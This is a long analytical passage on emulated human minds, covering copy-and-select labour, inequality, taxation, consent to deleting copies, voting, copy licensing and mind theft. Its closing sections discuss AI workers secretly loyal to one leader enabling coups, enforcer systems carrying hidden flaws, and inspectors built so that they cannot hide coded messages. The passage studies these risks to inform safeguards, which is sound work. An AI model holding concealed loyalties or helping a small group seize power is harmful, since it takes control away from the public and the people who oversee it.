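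Hanson also treats the 10 billion people as independent draws, which makes the effective pool too large. A smaller pool widens the best person's lead over the second best. If only 1,000 people were available for copying, the best would produce only about twice as much as the median but about 7 percent more than the second best. But the lead shrinks if the runner-up can hire the same teachers and copy the same methods.

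Selection among copies also makes a lineage's success depend partly on luck. Suppose the two leading lineages each hold a contest among 100 copies, and copies of one person vary half as much as strangers do. The winner's quality would typically differ from her lineage's expected result by about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the average gap of 0.147 between the lineages. The runner-up's best copy would beat the leader's about a third of the time. A lineage could therefore lose its premium, and perhaps most of its jobs, after one unlucky contest. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagined the "sheer brutal terror" of being a worker whose existence depends on staying in first place.

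### When numbers cannot replace quality

Some people earn far more than rivals who are nearly as good, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. According to Epoch AI, the effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that more work of slightly lower quality is a poor substitute. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds but received most of the attention, and no number of slower sprinters could have replaced him.

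Copying would give almost any worker a large market. A plumber or contract lawyer can serve only a few clients at a time, which is one reason pay varies less within those occupations than among musicians. A million copies of one worker could serve a million clients, so the superstar effect, in which the best earn far more than the rest, could spread to ordinary trades. The reward might go to the lineage rather than to the individual copy.

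The size of the reward depends on whether more workers can substitute for better ones. In the cooling system example, 103 copies of the runner-up do the work of 100 copies of the best, so nobody will pay more than a 3 percent premium for the best. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI company that can afford only ten large experiments. A superstar researcher learns something from three of them and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all end up with the same two insights. Here the company might pay far more than 3 percent extra, and the best lineage could capture much of the value of the third insight.

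High pay is an unreliable guide to whom to copy. The best-paid AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. If they were a hundred times better, copying one would speed up research enormously. Epoch AI points out that the difference in quality could be much smaller if most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect. The researchers' pay also reflects scarcity, and a second copy of the same researcher may add little that the first didn't.

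### Who owns the winner

Suppose copies of the best engineer fill a million jobs and each produces 3 percent more than a copy of the runner-up would. The extra output equals the work of 30,000 people, worth $3 billion a year at $100,000 per worker. The 100-copy contest that found her used 3,000 engineer-days, worth about $820,000 at the same rate. The extra output would cover that cost in less than three hours.

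If the winning copy owns herself and controls all later copying, she can charge each copy up to $3,000 a year and collect the whole $3 billion. But the later copies also remember winning, and may have the same rights. If each can copy herself freely, they will undercut one another until the premium disappears, and their customers will gain instead.

The 99 losing copies get nothing unless the engineer arranges a share for them before she copies herself. She has good reason to, because she is equally likely to end up as any of the 100 copies. Equal shares would give each copy $30 million a year.

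Under the kind of contract Hanson describes, each working copy would pay her lineage about 3 percent of what she earns, which comes to $3 billion a year from a million workers. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the lineage's owners might not spend the money on leisure for the workers. Hanson agreed that it wasn't obvious they would, and explained that he had calculated only how much there would be to spend. If the lineage divided the money equally among the workers, each would get $3,000 a year. If the founder controlled it, the workers might get nothing beyond their running costs.

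Outside investors could take some or all of the gains. An ordinary lender would get back the loan with interest, and the engineer would keep the rest. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the financing might be more like a joint investment, in which the backer shares the profits. A company that owned her saved state could take the entire $3 billion and pay the copies only what it costs to run them.

Such a company might buy the rights cheaply, because it could approach candidates before anyone knew who would win. If 10,000 engineers are equally likely to turn out best, each one's rights to a year's premium have an expected value of $300,000. Many would accept less in exchange for a guaranteed payment now. A company that bought the rights from all 10,000 would be sure to hold the winner's.

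The owners of computers may do better than any of these parties while hardware is scarce. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that if one H100 processor could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the current price. Clark describes this as temporary. Once factories had made enough processors, the rent would fall towards their production cost, and the gain would pass to customers or to whoever owned the best saved states.

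### A thousand lineages, or a few dozen

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, each known to everyone by a single name, such as "John". A thousand people out of 10 billion is one in ten million, and Hanson compares the lineages' members to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects these lineages to know one another well and to discriminate against less common ones, which would make it harder for newcomers to get established.

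His 1994 paper describes an even more concentrated outcome. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying the result, or if hardware is cheap enough to run even the first minds very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. By the time anyone scanned an equally talented newcomer, those few dozen would have more experience, lower costs and a track record employers could check.

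Hanson expects a delay to increase the first lineage's lead, because hardware would keep getting cheaper. Suppose the first lineage always starts a year before the next. If the hardware runs minds at ten times human speed, the first lineage gains ten years of experience before it has a rival. If a ban delays the start until hardware can run minds at a hundred times human speed, it gains a hundred years. He writes that, if anything, people who want a fairer start should try to speed up the research.

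The argument holds only if the first group is very small. A government could use the delay to have thousands of people scanned before it allowed anyone to sell copies. A long head start may also matter less over time. In his book, Hanson predicts that minds will become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, and that later scans will be of younger people, who are better at learning. Still, if the first emulation costs tens of billions of dollars, as Schons expects, few people could afford to challenge the early lineages for some time.

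### Living on capital

Most people would belong to none of these lineages. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) point out in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that the cost of doing a job by machine limits what a human can charge for it. They call human labour economically redundant when that cost falls below what a person needs to live on. If a digital engineer costs $5,000 a year to run, a human who does the same work can't earn more than that and needs other income.

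Hanson's advice to rely on investments instead of wages would work for most people if they all held roughly the same mix of assets, but at present they don't. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Real estate makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, and a cheap house would be of little use to an automated economy.

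Rapid growth could make even small shareholdings valuable. If total dividends grew fiftyfold, an average household in the poorer half would receive about as much in dividends as the average American household does today. At the monthly doubling Karnofsky imagines, that growth would take less than six months. But 42 percent of Americans own no shares, and growth would do nothing for them without redistribution.

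Patel and the economist Trammell argue that the gap would then keep widening. In the past, investment partly offset the inequality it created. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers became plentiful, the return on owning one fell and wages rose. If machines can use the hammers, returns need not fall, and capital's share of income could approach 100 percent.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if rich and poor saved the same fraction of their incomes and earned the same returns. It could rise further because the rich tend to save a larger fraction and earn higher returns. Moll, Rachel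 and Restrepo had already argued in *Uneven Growth* (2021) that automation increases inequality through capital incomes as well as wages.

New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down." Whether digital people can be owned depends on the law. If a million copies of the engineer own themselves, the $103 billion they earn each year counts as wages. If a company owns their saved state, the same money, minus the cost of running them, is income from capital. Human workers would lose their wages in both cases. This difference in how the copies' earnings are classified helps explain why Hanson predicts that wages will make up a larger share of world income while Trammell and Patel predict that labour's share will vanish.

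Trammell and Patel expect that, over a very long time, almost everything will come to belong to those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. They define the right amount by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Hanson reached much the same rule when he asked which lineages evolution would favour.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share could rise to 70 or 80 percent and then stop. It could reach 100 percent only if humans had no comparative advantage in any task, or if investment stayed profitable however much capital already existed. The second condition is hard to meet because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new capital must earn at least 33 percent a year forever.

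Digital people would weaken the first of these objections, since a copy of a human mind could do nearly any job that doesn't require a human body. They might strengthen the second, because a trained copy loses value as soon as another contest produces a better one. The exact final split of income between capital and digital workers matters little to humans without capital, though. If capital took 80 percent and digital workers took the other 20, those humans would still have no income.

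A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay doubted that even rich humans would keep their share. The reader argued that AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than humans do and would end up owning most of the capital. Digital people who could do a year's research in a day would have a similar advantage, and could grow richer than human investors without seizing anything.

### Taxing the gains

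Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, but a flat tax on each copy wouldn't reduce the best lineage's premium. Suppose every copy owes $5,000 a year. The runner-up's copies then cost $105,000 each, so they raise their price from $1,000 to $1,050 per cooling system. Copies of the best engineer charge the same price, design 103 systems and have $3,150 left after costs and tax, slightly more than before. Customers pay the tax through the higher price, though they could get the money back if the government shared out the revenue.

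A tax on the premium itself would work better, because the best lineage would still want the jobs if it kept only $300 of its $3,000 premium per worker. Land taxes have the same advantage, because the amount of land doesn't shrink when governments tax it, and Korinek and Juelfs recommend relying on them more as wages decline. But the premium is only about 3 percent of what these workers earn, and taxing most of it would give lineages less reason to search for better copies. Natural resources are also a small tax base, which Trammell and Patel estimate at about 5 percent of world income.

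They therefore favour a progressive tax on capital, agreed among countries. An investor can escape a national tax by putting new money elsewhere. At a 5 percent return, an investor who reinvests abroad takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a 100 percent return, it takes less than a year. The saved states of digital people could be moved even faster, over a data link, so a government would find it easier to tax the computers that run them.

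Albrecht objects that people would still save less under a worldwide tax, which would reduce capital and lower wages. This objection is serious while humans live mainly on their wages, but weaker once they don't, because some income from a smaller economy is better for them than none from a larger one. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. It would still allow ownership to become more concentrated.

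The revenue could pay for a basic income, which Korinek and Juelfs prefer to benefits that require people to work. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) also favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income goes to the owners of capital.

With digital people, governments would first have to decide whose incomes to compare. In Overcoming Bias' *Em Redistribution*, Hanson distinguishes lineages whose members are well off on average from large lineages that are rich in total. The engineer's lineage earns $103 billion a year, but each member has only $3,000 left after running costs. A retired human with $10 million in shares is far richer than any of them. Taxing lineages by total income could therefore take money from poor workers and give it to much richer individuals. Hanson notes that governments have almost never redistributed from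 families with many descendants to families with few.

Counting each copy separately would instead reward copying. Suppose every person receives a basic income of $20,000 a year and a copy costs $10,000 a year to run. Each new copy would bring its lineage a profit of $10,000 a year, even if the copy did no work. Trammell and Patel warn that capping inequality could leave the future to the families with the highest birthrates. A lineage of copies could grow much faster than a family, adding a million claimants as soon as it had the hardware to run them.

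## Whether copies would accept being discarded, and whether it would wrong them

A lineage would add far fewer claimants to a basic income if its copies stopped running once their work was done. Searching with copies also costs less if they are willing to stop, because every rejected copy that refuses deletion needs hardware from then on.

One of Hanson's readers described a lineage in which one member learns a new technology, and copies of her then replace all the others. Suppose the lineage has 10,000 engineers and the technology takes 60 days to learn. Teaching everyone would take 600,000 engineer-days, while teaching one takes 60. The lineage needs no extra hardware if the other 9,999 accept deletion, but if they insist on running at full speed, it needs about twice as much hardware, and more again after the next new technology.

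Members of the lineage who would vote against being switched off might accept the plan if they could retire instead. Running the 9,999 retired copies at a thousandth of normal speed would take about as much computing as ten working engineers use. The cost of that computing would cancel out the lineage's savings on training after about 164 years.

### What retirement costs

Retirement takes more computing relative to the work done when copies work only briefly. Suppose a digital person starts 300 copies for each of 250 one-day tasks a year and keeps only the best copy each time. That leaves 74,750 retirees a year. At a thousandth of normal speed, they use as much computing as about 75 people at full speed. This adds up each year, so after ten years the retirees use as much computing as about 750 people, while the tasks still use only 300 copies at a time.

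At that speed, a copy's retirement takes a thousand times as long as her job to use the same amount of computing. That is 82 years for an engineer who spent 30 days on a cooling system, less than three years for a copy who worked one day, and 42 days for one of Shulman's peak-state workers, started for an hour's job. The variants that use the largest number of short-lived copies therefore depend most on deleting them.

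If the number of tasks doubled every year, all the retired copies together would never use more than about half as much computing as the current contests. Their computing use would become a problem once growth slowed.

These figures assume that a mind's running costs fall in proportion to its speed. However, a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one, and according to the 2026 memo on emulation, memory is the tighter limit. An operator could get around this by running a thousand communities of retirees in turn. Each would run at full speed for one day, then spend 999 days in cheap storage. The retirees would not notice the gaps. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth 2010) describes a patient whose surgeons halt his brain activity for an hour and then restart it. Anyone who thinks that patient survives should have little objection to this kind of retirement.

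Slow retirement would still require a very long-lasting promise. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed needs a thousand calendar years to experience one more year. If the prepaid contract in Cold Takes' optimistic scenario counts calendar time, a copy of a 40-year-old who retired immediately at that speed might experience only about 22 days before the contract ended.

Retirement would be less isolating if workers ran much faster than humans. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that a typical digital person would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so one who slowed down a thousandfold would live at human speed and could talk normally with biological people. According to Gizmodo, Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has written on the ethics of emulation, asks whether emulations have a right to live in real time for this reason. The retiree would still lose touch with her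 former colleagues, who would live through nearly three years during each of her days.

### Three offers to a temporary copy

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* includes a conversation between a temporary copy and her original. The original has a report due and hires a company that makes such copies, but she only half listens to its explanation. The copy wakes up in a hotel room and joins a video call, where she sees the original, who asks her to write the first half of the report.

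The original first offers the copy a day's work and dinner with her favourite people, after which the copy will go to sleep and "wake up as the original", without any memory of that day. The copy says this might be dying. The original replies that an ordinary night could also be described as one person ceasing to exist and a new one waking up with the same body, mind and friends. If the copy won't work, she will lose the dinner, spend the day in or near the hotel, and end that night anyway.

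If the copy still refuses, the original offers retirement, which costs her extra. The copy would do the work and then move to a slower community, where she would find copies of many people she knows but might need a new job. The original's last offer is to let the copy keep living at normal speed, like an identical twin. The two would have to sort out their jobs and relationships, and neither could ever make a temporary copy again.

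The order of the offers matters because the copy can at first refuse the work but cannot avoid being discarded, and she is told about the option to retire only because she objects. The person persuading her also has a deadline and is reading from the company's script. Karnofsky explains that he made the original inattentive to keep the sketch vivid. He expects most people to think the conversation through before copying themselves, ideally with the help of required consultations.

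That would deal with the copy's ignorance, but a well-informed copy could hold out for the last offer. If 1 percent of the 74,750 losers in the earlier example did so and could not earn enough to support themselves, the first year's refusers would need as much computing as 748 people at full speed, ten times what retiring everyone would take.

The ban on further temporary copies discourages losing copies from choosing to stay, but it could also end the contests. Suppose the ban covered the whole lineage, so that one loser choosing to stay would stop all further contests. If each loser independently had a one in 1,000 chance of choosing to stay, the first contest among 300 copies would have a 26 percent chance of being the last. With a one in 100 chance of each loser staying, that figure would be 95 percent.

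### Death or a lost day

Being discarded differs from falling asleep in that nobody will remember the copy's day in the hotel, whereas a sleeper usually remembers the previous day. How bad that is for her depends on what it takes for a person to survive.

One view is that a copy is a separate person from the moment she wakes up, so deleting her kills her even though her original lives on. Hanson expected evolution to favour people who would regard the deletion of a failed copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. In their view, they would lose only their experiences since the last copying.

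In the passages Shulman quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity itself. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 70 may remember nothing about being seven, but a chain of connections through the intervening years links her to that child.

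This view is more comforting to the original before copying than to the temporary copy that evening. The original's plans and memories will continue in everyone started from her saved state. The copy was started from that state too, but nothing she thought or did that day will continue in anyone. In Shulman's terms, the woman who survives is the temporary copy's "copy-sibling", not her "copy-descendant". He notes that people who care mainly about psychological similarity might agree with Hanson about the deletion. Someone who thinks survival requires a forward chain of memories and intentions has more reason to call the deletion death.

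Copies also become less alike as their lives diverge. In Karnofsky's other sketch, a digital person named Alice says death frightens her because nobody like her would be left, her life story would break off, and the people who care about her would lose her. After a 30-day contest, the winner is still very much like each loser and can go home to the same family. But if a loser was two days from finishing a design she was proud of, that part of her life story breaks off. If the 10,000 engineers in the new technology example had diverged five years ago, copies of the one who learned the technology couldn't simply take over another engineer's five years of friendships.

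Employers could reduce this loss by keeping copies short-lived, but those are the copies who cost the most to retire relative to their work.

Philosophers disagree even about simpler cases. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020. Of the 1,575 who answered a question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 35 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 40 percent that the person dies. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 27 percent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54 percent death. Neither question covers a temporary copy, because the original does not live on alongside the copy.

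Copying people and keeping the best copy would require only a minority to be willing. If 27 percent of engineers were willing to end as temporary copies, and their willingness was unrelated to skill, an employer choosing among 10,000 engineers would still have 2,700 candidates. The best of them would be about 3.5 standard deviations above average in skill, compared with 3.85 for the best of all 10,000. However, someone could believe that she would survive uploading and still refuse to be a temporary copy.

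### Agreeing in advance

Whether copies would refuse deletion and whether deletion would wrong them are separate questions. According to Cold Takes, digital people would believe they were conscious even if they were not. Copies that were not conscious would therefore presumably resist just as hard, even if deleting them harmed nobody. A conscious copy might also agree to be deleted and still be wronged by it.

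The 99 losing engineers had a month of life that they would otherwise not have had, which justifies creating them but not deleting them. Parents who gave a child ten happy years could not excuse killing her by saying that she would otherwise never have been born. Deletion therefore cannot be defended by asking, as Hanson's contract lawyer does, whether a copy's life will be worth living.

A copy also cannot agree before she exists. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that someone else, such as an ethics committee, could consent to a digital mind's creation, as parents implicitly do for a child. Whoever consented would also have a duty not to harm the mind intentionally, so their consent would not permit deleting it if deletion is a harm.

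The engineer is in a stronger position than a parent because every copy will remember agreeing. If she survives in all her copies, she is accepting a risk for herself, and her consent should count for a lot. If each copy is a new person, she is agreeing to the deaths of 99 other people, so advance consent is weakest in the case where deletion is most serious.

A copy may also change her mind when she learns that she has lost. People who volunteer for medical trials can normally withdraw, even if they fully understood the risks when they signed up. In Cold Takes' scenario, the owner of a server must stop running any digital person who asks to stop existing, but cannot make other significant changes to her life without her consent. Under these rules, a losing copy could choose to stop existing before her contract ended, and the original's promise would not bind her. An employer would have to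 budget for an unknown number of refusals. He could estimate the number by offering a real choice to a sample of copies, but would then have to support those who refused.

Philosophers who write about emulation tend to give the copy the benefit of the doubt. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals, which BioEdge describes as assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. If we apply the principle to people, a copy's refusal to be discarded should count as much as the original's would.

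BioEdge also asks whether an emulated animal is really dead while identical copies remain, and whether repeatedly deleting copies would respect its dignity. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* mentions Sandberg's idea of "partial deaths", after which a mind is restored from a backup. The two questions could have different answers. Even if each deletion takes away only a day of life, an employer who deletes 74,750 people a year may still be treating them as disposable.

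### Consent from minds selected to consent

A copy's agreement to be deleted means less if selection or training produced it, which Hanson and Shulman think could happen. If a company keeps only the minds that agree to deletion, all its workers will agree whether or not deletion harms them, so their agreement is no evidence that deletion is harmless.

A company could also try one script after another on fresh copies until a copy agreed. If it then deleted the copies who had refused, it would have killed people to get willing workers.

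Selection doesn't always make consent worthless. Fire brigades choose people who are willing to enter burning buildings, and we still regard their courage as their own. The soldier in Shulman's example might have been ready to die for her country long before anyone could profit from her willingness. But firefighters can resign, and rejected applicants go on living, unlike discarded copies.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. One such intuition may be that nobody could sincerely agree to be disposable, since people formed it in a world where everyone dies once and leaves no copies. A digital person who believes she survives in her other copies may find it insulting if others insist on keeping her alive.

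An employer could learn more about what his copies want by offering retirement to every copy that loses, with no penalty for her or her lineage. If contests last 30 days, this would add little to his costs for decades. If most of the losers still chose to end, and nobody had deleted similar copies for refusing, he would have much better reason to believe what they say.

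## Rules for populations that can copy themselves

No employer has to offer retirement to losing copies unless a law requires it, and existing institutions would struggle to make and enforce such laws. Elections and criminal courts rely on the assumptions that a new adult takes about twenty years to raise and that no two people have the same mind.

### Votes

Suppose one side wins an election among humans by six million votes to four million. A lineage that preferred the losing side could reverse the result with just over two million copies. If a copy costs $5,000 a year to run, running them all on election day would cost about $27 million. Requiring voters to have lived in the country for a year would raise the cost to $10 billion, but running the copies at a thousandth of human speed would cut that to about $10 million.

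In his book, Hanson concludes that one vote per digital person "works badly" and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a vote. He acknowledges that this would require intrusive monitoring of how fast each voter runs. It would also put humans at a disadvantage, because a digital person running 1,000 times as fast as a human, which Hanson considers typical, would have 1,000 votes. Rich lineages could also buy influence by renting faster hardware.

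Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If the engineer made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote. This removes the incentive to copy for votes, but a lineage that did a tenth of a country's work could end up with no more say than one retired human. A reader of *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post about democracy among digital people, thought that giving each copy a vote would severely restrict legal copying. He also saw a problem with the alternative he described, a huge majority of copies without a vote.

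Shulman and Bostrom judge rules for digital people who can copy themselves by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans who could duplicate themselves. They think constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. This reasoning is persuasive for a copy made last week, who adds no new opinion, but much less so for one made twenty years ago who has since built a different life. A government could let each copy's share of a vote grow into a full vote over 18 years. It would have to count calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 18 years in less than a week.

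Shulman and Bostrom's case for special rules rests partly on the idea that digital minds could have very strong claims to resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that benefits more than any human could with a large number of minds that each benefit an ordinary amount. The difference matters for voting because each member of a million-copy lineage asks for no more than a human voter does, so a government cannot justify giving her a millionth of a vote by saying that she wants too much.

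In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Such copies would have the same moral status as anyone else, but giving them full votes would reward the crime. The obvious objection is that the copies would lose their votes for something their creator did, although many of them might be copies of that creator and remember deciding to do it.

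Even without fraud, digital people could become the great majority of voters and so control welfare payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of digital minds who live well and want to protect humans and animals. They recognize that it may be wrong to design someone's preferences to secure her consent, as it might be wrong to engineer a child's genes for obedience. They reply that a programmer who builds a mind has to give it some preferences, and might be able to build one with no hidden desires that conflict with those preferences. Neither reply helps much with a copied human, who already has her own preferences and inner conflicts. A government could instead copy people who already care about minorities, but it would then be choosing its own voters.

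The blog post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that the whole list is too conservative, because Bostrom and Shulman are adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories will not survive. This criticism has force if minds come to merge and split freely, because nobody could then say how many voters there were. Copies of whole people are easier to handle because a government can still count them.

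### Permission to copy

A government could also control copying and leave the voting rules alone. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Countries would soon restrict this, if only because some people would have thousands of children they couldn't support and bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota.

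A bond works much like the prepaid contract in Karnofsky's optimistic scenario. At $5,000 a year and 5 percent interest, supporting one copy for 60 years takes a deposit of about $95,000. The engineer's contest among 100 copies would need about $9.5 million, although the computing costs only about $41,000. If the copies run at human speed, all of them choose to end after 30 days, and the state then returns the money, the employer loses only about $39,000 in interest, which roughly doubles the cost of the contest. But a bond, like a ban on deleting copies, would favour lineages whose members don't mind ending.

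A quota limits the number of copies however rich a lineage is, so it could keep wages up. But if contract lawyers earned $100,000 a year and cost $5,000 to run, each secret copy would make a profit of $95,000 a year. The higher the quota kept wages, the more profitable it would be to break it. If the quota counted only copies running at the same time, the employer could hold the cooling system contest on a single permit, without breaking the quota, by running the hundred copies one after another. At human speed, that would take 3,000 days instead of 30.

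Licences to create copies would govern how the copies live. Bostrom and Shulman argue that governments must regulate the creation of digital minds because a firm or a state may lack a parent's sympathy for the minds it creates. They don't think informed consent is enough protection, since one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. A licence would therefore need to set minimum conditions that a copy could not sign away. A tax on each copy would protect copies less, because it would only discourage makers from creating copies worth less to them than the tax.

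Hanson suggests in a footnote that courts could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does. If the punishment were a fine, the lineage could insure against it. Suppose a lineage has 10,000 members, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of committing a crime that carries a $1 million fine. The insurer would expect one fine a year, so insurance would cost each member about $100 plus the insurer's margin. But if a flaw in the original led all 10,000 to commit the crime in the same year, the fines would come to $10 billion. An insurer would want to examine the saved state before taking that risk, and might refuse to insure a lineage above a certain size.

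Hanson has proposed a similar scheme for humans, in which somebody with money at stake would also do much of the supervision. Everyone would need an insurer that would pay the state a fine for any crime they committed, and people could lower their premiums by accepting a curfew or sharing liability with friends.

Collective liability is hard to justify when copies have long lived apart. Hanson argued in a mailing-list message, *Re: Forks, Duplicates, and Justice*, that courts should not punish the other copies if the split happened so long ago that the original could not have foreseen and prevented the crime. If she could have prevented it, he considered the question open. An archived copy from just before the split might help a court decide, because its owner could ask it what it was planning. A court could then more easily justify fining the 99 losing engineers for a fraud the winner had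 planned before the contest began than for one she thought of ten years later.

Fines also work better than prison against groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves. Bostrom and Shulman note that threats of personal punishment would not deter such people, so courts might have to target the group's goals or its creators. A fine takes money the group would have spent on those goals.

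| Rule | What it would prevent | Who would enforce it | How a rival state could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Copies with bad lives | Inspectors with access to computers | Firms make copies there and import their work |
| Quota | Falling wages and runaway numbers | Officials who count copies on all hardware | It sets no limit and grows faster |
| Bond | Copies with no means of support | An agency that holds the deposits | It asks for no deposit |
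| Tax per copy | Copies worth less than the tax | A tax office that meters computers | Lineages send their saved states there |
| Lineage liability | Crimes that benefit the lineage | Courts and insurers | It shelters the lineage's assets from fines |

Liability looks the least vulnerable to foreign competition, because a country could require insurance from every lineage that trades there, wherever its copies run. Checking a foreign lineage's quota or living conditions would be much harder, since a buyer can't tell from a finished contract how its author lives. Even so, Bostrom and Shulman warn against rules so burdensome that the most conscientious countries and companies fall behind, and they would prefer many countries to act together.

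### Stolen minds

All five rules assume that the authorities know who has a copy of whom. If they don't, pirates who got hold of one saved state could copy it into millions of hidden slaves and force them to work under torture, according to Hanson's 1994 paper. Hanson expects this threat to make digital people somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if someone breaks in, and avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

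Backups make theft harder to prevent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that digital people could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. Saving every five minutes would produce 144 saved copies over a 12-hour working day, and a thief could use any of them. Copying and selecting also requires saved copies, so an employer can't avoid the risk by keeping none.

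Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. It could also ruin a lineage that lives off its training, or even a country whose wealth consists largely of trained minds. The victim might not notice, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The attraction would be even greater in war, because an army could delete a country's digital people, install its own on the same computers and keep the production. Killing a human population destroys most of what the country could produce.

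A copy might also sell her own saved state. Because she has all her lineage's training, the buyer could make more workers from that state without paying the lineage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may have to restrict such sales, because otherwise nobody would invest in training. The law would still have to let a copy change jobs, even though she takes her skills with her.

Governments would have to look inside privately owned computers to find stolen minds. In *Rules*, the chapter of *The Age of Em* on law, Hanson describes an isolated copy of a police officer who reads private files in detail. If she finds no crime, she ends, and outsiders learn only that she found none. Bostrom and Shulman add that the inspector's source code could be public, so that everyone could check how she worked. This would protect privacy far better than an ordinary search, but each inspection would involve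 creating a person and then ending her. If she reported a crime and then forgot the inspection, nobody could question her about her reasons, so a fair system would need a second inspector or preserved evidence before anyone was punished.

If minds were cheaper to run, copying them would be more productive and every rule about it would be harder to enforce. If one mind needed about $600 million of hardware, as the 2026 memo's estimate implies, few thieves could afford to run even one slave, and inspectors would only need to watch a few large data centres. If the hardware cost $100,000, as Karnofsky estimates, a criminal could hide hundreds of people in a warehouse.

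Theft would also cause problems for the voting rules. Suppose police free a million stolen copies of the engineer. If the copies share her one vote with her, the theft leaves her with almost none of it. If each freed copy gets a full vote, a lineage could stage a theft to win an election.

Current proposals on legal status concern AI systems in general. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. If a court counted emulations as AI systems under such a law, stealing an emulation's saved state would be a crime against the file's owner, and enslaved copies would have no standing to sue.

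### Guards who never change

Shulman describes how loyal copies could help rival countries enforce an agreement, such as a ban on dangerous experiments with minds. Each country supplies copies from its own lineage to joint inspection teams. An open-source program houses each team and protects it from tampering, and every country can see what the inspectors see. Any inspector can raise the alarm alone. Messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them. The inspectors regularly revert to earlier saved versions of themselves and forget any secrets they have learned, so a country can admit them without helping its enemies plan an attack.

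The states would still have to trust the inspectors' minds. Bostrom and Shulman consider "treaty bots", artificial enforcers that two rivals build together. If one side is much less skilled, it may miss a hidden flaw that the other has put in. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the enforcer and the more skilled side inspect it. This fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough enforcer, so it helps most when the technical gap is moderate.

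Within a country, the same loyalty could serve a dictator. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse an order or warn the intended victims. The possibility that soldiers will refuse is an implicit guardrail, a term from "The end of implicit guardrails", a chapter in Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025), a book on how democracy must change in the age of AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI workers built to be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and about small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. The AI workers need not be conscious, so the danger could arise long before digital people exist.

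Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among digital people. A ruler could run faster than her opponents and fill sensitive posts with temporary copies of herself. To reassure a wary citizen, she could put a copy of him and a copy of herself into a sealed computer that outputs only one yes or no. His copy could study the state secrets and report whether he would approve. This could make government more accountable, as long as the ruler can't repeat the test on fresh copies until one says yes.

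Bostrom and Shulman recommend that digital security forces operate only under the joint control of several groups in society. For example, a parliament, a court and an opposition party might each have to approve the saved state from which a police force is copied, and each keep its own means of stopping the force. That would make a coup harder, but the groups could still agree to oppress everyone else.

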